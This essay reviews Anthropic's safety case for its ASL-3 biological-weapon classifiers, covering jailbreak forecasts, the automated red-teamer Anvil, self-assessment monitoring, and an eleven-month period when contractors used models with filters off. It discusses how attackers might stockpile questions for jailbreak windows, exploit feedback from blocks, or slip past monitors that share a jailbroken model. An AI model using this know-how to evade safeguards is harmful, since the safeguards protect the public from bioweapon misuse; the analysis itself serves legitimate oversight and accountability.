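In its reply about private jailbreaks, Anthropic assumes that different people tend to find the same weaknesses. This is plausible, but the report does not test it. In its answer on harmless-looking questions, Anthropic describes what the classifiers are for but gives no measurement of how well they do it. Vetting has also had gaps outside the exemption scheme. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted roughly 50,000 people with unfiltered access.

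Anthropic forecast that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The report does not show how the company arrived at this figure.

An attacker whose project takes 60 days could expect a working public jailbreak on 6 of those days if one is available one day in ten, or on 12 if one is available one day in five. The days would probably come in runs, because a jailbreak works until Anthropic fixes it. If each run lasted five days, a new jailbreak of this quality would appear every 25 to 50 days, and the attacker would get one or two runs during the project.

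That is enough time to ask dozens of questions, so even if the forecast was right, a patient attacker could save up questions and ask them then. Anthropic first replied that the answers would probably be somewhat degraded, which would limit what the attacker learned in that time, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. It also replied that it would keep quickly blocking the methods the attacker relied on. This second reply fits the threat model better, because someone who runs into an unexpected problem on day 30 may have to wait weeks for another working method.

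The company also thought that relatively few people would look for such jailbreaks, since the filters block so little ordinary use. It expected the defenses to improve as it repaired them, and it would consider more costly measures if public jailbreaks proved far more common than it had forecast. The Responsible Scaling Officer has 30 days to investigate and act on changes that could seriously weaken the company's argument. That is half the length of the project in the example, although routine repairs should be much quicker.

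### Two additions in October 2026

Anthropic has since automated part of the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026 it set a goal of using an internal method to match or beat the combined findings of its bounty participants. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September.

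The comparison covered eight challenges and three generations of production classifiers. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months. The system is called Anvil and is built on Claude, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In one of the bounties, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight questions.

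Anvil lets Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do, without waiting for someone to claim a reward. It also weakens an assumption behind the 2025 argument, in which Anthropic measured the difficulty of a jailbreak in hours of skilled human work. A capable AI system can now do better in a day or two. Attackers would still need a model willing to do the work and enough access to Claude to test their attempts, and heavy testing might expose them.

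The other addition, self-assessment, strengthens offline monitoring. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to judge the conversation. It notes whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method on 16 October, and Anthropic has used it since June for all kinds of misuse.

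On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The false-positive rate was 1%, which means 10,000 false flags for every million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the priority scores to decide where to look.

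Self-assessment works poorly for blocking attacks in real time. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes a test in which it cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%. Each block showed attackers what had triggered it, and they could try again with different wording. Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, where users do not see the result, and groups the flags by customer every night. Self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing cost.

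O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that self-assessment relies on the same model that an attacker has just jailbroken. This matters because two layers that each miss one attack in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat both. Zhang and colleagues report, however, that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, so it does not always fail where they do. Anthropic also keeps its separate classifiers running and uses the findings from self-assessment to improve them.

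## Did the deployment meet its commitments?

### Complaints at launch

On launch day, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused Anthropic of dropping a promise from its first RSP. In September 2023 the company had committed to define ASL-4, the next level of protection, by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the RSP did not publicly define ASL-4, but Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model and said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

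A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. In October 2024 Anthropic had changed the levels into sets of increasingly strict safeguards and dropped its requirement to define each one in advance. The company later added that the current RSP does contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise went further, because it required Anthropic to have both the thresholds and "warning sign evaluations" ready before it trained an ASL-3 model.

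Anthropic dropped the promise seven months before the launch, through its own amendment process. The change was public, but the summary of changes left it out, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it. Under version 2.2, this was not a breach. One reader of Lovely's post wondered whether Anthropic had broken even the 2023 wording, since it never said that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold. That defense is weak because the promise was meant to ensure that Anthropic planned the next level before the models got there, and by May 2025 it could no longer rule out that they had reached the current one.

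Lovely acknowledged that Anthropic seemed to be keeping most of its commitments, but objected more to the company's ability to rewrite them. The spokesperson replied that changes need the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely doubted that the trust was much of a check. According to TIME, it was supposed to appoint three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website still listed only four directors in total.

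The other complaint concerned security. In version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote about which attackers the ASL-3 Security Standard has to stop. According to Anthropic's change log, the footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. Anthropic called the revision minor, while Lovely considered it a more significant retreat than the one on ASL-4.

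The amendment concerns theft of the model weights, not the classifiers, although anyone who stole the weights could use the model without the classifiers. Nothing in the change log suggests that Anthropic removed any controls, but the amendment made its commitment easier to meet just before the commitment applied. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that the exclusion was still in place fifteen months later and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers.

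### How the jailbreak forecast turned out

Anthropic's promises about the classifiers are easier to check because the company published a follow-up, its *Risk Report* (2026), in February. Anthropic had forecast that a highly effective jailbreak would be public on one day in every five to ten, or roughly 27 to 54 days over the nine months or so after the launch, but it knew of none in that period.

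This is a good result, but Anthropic can only count the jailbreaks it hears about. The firms it pays to search private forums had found no universal jailbreaks there either, but the company admitted that they might not have gained access to the right forums. Its bounty program did draw an average of more than 100 participants a month, and the top reward had risen from $26,000 to $45,000.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the company's next report in August, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the UK AI Security Institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. He did not think the institute was close to the limit of what a skilled team could find. If he is right, a lack of reports to the bounty program is weak evidence that nobody has a private jailbreak.

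The record on repairs is worse. In 2025 Anthropic had said it could often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. In February 2026 it wrote that the jailbreaks it learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all but the most recent, but it gave no repair times, so outsiders cannot check whether the repairs were prompt enough to meet the RSP. The admission weakens the 2025 argument, which depended on jailbreaks being short-lived.

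Two things make the problem less serious. Most of the jailbreaks seemed to make Claude's answers worse, although Anthropic's testing of this was limited. Many also exploited overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may have blocked others that nobody had reported.

By February 2026, Anthropic had also "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because the results were not actionable enough. In May 2025 it had relied on this layer to help meet two of the seven criteria. The change may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it left the company more dependent on outsiders to tell it what the real-time filters had missed. The self-assessment method that Anthropic began using in June 2026 partly made up for this.

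Anthropic kept other promises. It had said it would reassess its argument at least once a year, and did so after nine months. Before significant changes to the classifiers, it generally ran a dedicated bounty to check that the new version was robust. From November 2025 it also stopped exempting large customers' entire organisations, and exempted only employees who could show that they needed it.

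### Eleven months without filters

In its February report, Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible". It did not yet know, or at least did not take into account, that a large group of people had been using its models without the classifiers since the first day of the ASL-3 protections.

From May 2025 until April 2026, The Next Web reported, the blocking classifiers did not run on any traffic from contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, who converse with models and judge the answers. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its second Risk Report. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

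The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the classifiers would have caught. Suspicious requests therefore never reached a reviewer, and the only way to find them later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic acknowledged that many of the vendors that vetted these contractors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

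The contractors far outnumbered the groups Anthropic had exempted on purpose. In February, Anthropic had listed up to 10,000 exemptions for one life sciences company, a fifth of the number of contractors, along with exemptions for people with US security clearances on classified networks and for a few hundred other users.

In footnotes to both the 2025 and the February 2026 reports, Anthropic had already written that if its output classifiers went down and Claude answered harmful questions as a result, it would consider this worse than a period in which a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such events to be rare. The general public could not use the contractor gap, and Claude's refusal training may still have stopped direct requests. But the gap lasted eleven months, and using it took no skill at jailbreaking.

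To find out whether anyone had taken advantage, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. The Next Web gives the results:

- The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.
- Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them.
- Another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises.
- That left 62. Staff read all of these, plus 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random.

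They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that could have served harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about the person described in Anthropic's footnote, who takes a red-teaming job to ask dangerous questions. That person's transcripts would be among the 378 and would look much like everyone else's. Even if staff could tell the difference, and five of the 378 transcripts were malicious, a sample of 30 would miss all five about two times in three.

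The point about short conversations is also weaker than it sounds. The average contractor had almost 2,700 exchanges, and the persistent attacker Anthropic worries about most could spread questions over dozens of short conversations. But most contractors were presumably doing their assigned work, and an attacker would first have had to notice that the filters were off.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It also retroactively changed its February rating from very low to low.

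Mowshowitz thought this worry was "in exactly the right place", and was troubled less by the mistake than by how long it had lasted and how many people it had affected. Mowshowitz now expects that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have avoided them rather than defeated them. That is a serious criticism of the 2025 safety case, where most of Anthropic's evidence concerned how hard the filters were to defeat. Still, Mowshowitz accepted "low, but not negligible" as a reasonable rating for now. The report as a whole was a moderately positive surprise, because Mowshowitz had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

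A smaller incident came to light the same month the gap closed. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks, and contained it within 90 minutes.

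### Was the gap a breach?

Version 2.2 of the RSP was in force for about nine of the eleven months, so its seven criteria are the right test for most of the period.

In Anthropic's defense, the red-teaming criterion covers only "generally accessible systems", and the public could not use the feedback platforms without first getting a job at a vendor. The gap did not make the filters on Claude.ai any easier to bypass, and it does not affect the strength of the red-teaming evidence from 2025.

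A further defense is that collecting feedback is arguably part of developing a model, not deploying it, and that the trusted-user criterion seems to be about exemptions a company grants deliberately, for which Anthropic had rules. Anthropic had also set out in advance what it would monitor, as the policy required. After learning of the gap, it searched the transcripts and published an embarrassing result. On this reading, Anthropic had a compliant plan and made a mistake in carrying it out.

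The deployment is hardest to defend on the trusted-user criterion. As quoted in Anthropic's 2025 report, it requires a company that shares a model with reduced safeguards to "demonstrate that an alternative set of controls will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Suggested controls include vetting, monitoring and log retention. The contractors had reduced safeguards, but their vetting was often poor and the flag had switched off the monitoring. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, which made the later search possible, but nobody was checking them for this purpose at the time. That the exemption was an accident is little defense, because a company cannot demonstrate anything about the controls on a group it has overlooked.

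It is less clear whether Anthropic met the monitoring criterion. It had the required plan and regular reviews. But in May 2025 it had also promised to inventory its models across the products and platforms through which people reach them, and to check that each still had its classifiers and other protections. In February 2026 Anthropic said it did this periodically. It also described regular tests that send the same prompts to Amazon's, Google's and its own platforms to confirm that all three block the same content.

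Tests like these cannot find a problem on a platform that nobody thought to include. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Either Anthropic left the platforms out of its inventory or it included them and did not notice that they had no filters. In both cases, the inventory did not do what Anthropic had promised it would.

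The remaining criteria add less:

- **Threat modeling** had a hole in it, although the criterion expects the company to revise its map of threats, and Anthropic did.
- **Defense in depth** suffered because a single flag removed both the filter and the record of what the filter would have caught.
- **Rapid remediation** covers compromises of the system. Eleven months is not rapid, but Anthropic can reply that it found no sign that anyone had exploited the gap.
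- **Third-party environments** seems aimed at partners that host the models, such as cloud companies. It is unclear whether a vendor's feedback work counts, and Anthropic keeps its documentation for this criterion private.

The wording therefore favors Anthropic on red-teaming, while the case for a breach is stronger on trusted users and on the promised inventory. The lack of known misuse does not change this, because so few people want to build a biological weapon that a gap in a company's safeguards could go unexploited for a long time.

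### What version 3 changed

On 24 February 2026, about two months before the gap closed, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it describes as a comprehensive rewrite built around published safety goals and regular Risk Reports. The ASL-3 protections stayed in place, but Anthropic now judged them differently.

In its February report, Anthropic compared its biological safeguards with a recommendation for the whole industry. Under that recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its "product surfaces" or stealing model weights. Anthropic said that its ASL-3 models might be capable enough for the recommendation to apply, and that its argument was strong enough to satisfy it.

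This test is broader and looser than the seven criteria. It is also less clear that the contractor gap would fail it, because a platform for paid contractors is not obviously a product surface. Under version 3, the gap appears mainly as a change in a risk rating, and Mowshowitz doubts that any strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium".

A poor rating does not stop a release either. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky considers this an advantage because staff can be more candid when a report cannot block anything. The August report is some evidence for his view. The public learned about the gap through the reporting system that version 3 created, and Anthropic corrected its earlier rating in the same report.

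Outside checks remain limited. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined a different part of the February report, on AI that automates research. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. It did not request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz urged it to do so next time.

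Anthropic has also continued to revise its thresholds. In May 2026 it rewrote the one for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns better-resourced attackers than the novices the Opus 4 safeguards were designed to stop. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" such attackers, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give these attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording reasonable as a main scenario but worried that it leaves out other routes to harm. He also argued that companies should honor their thresholds even when they believe a particular crossing should not count.
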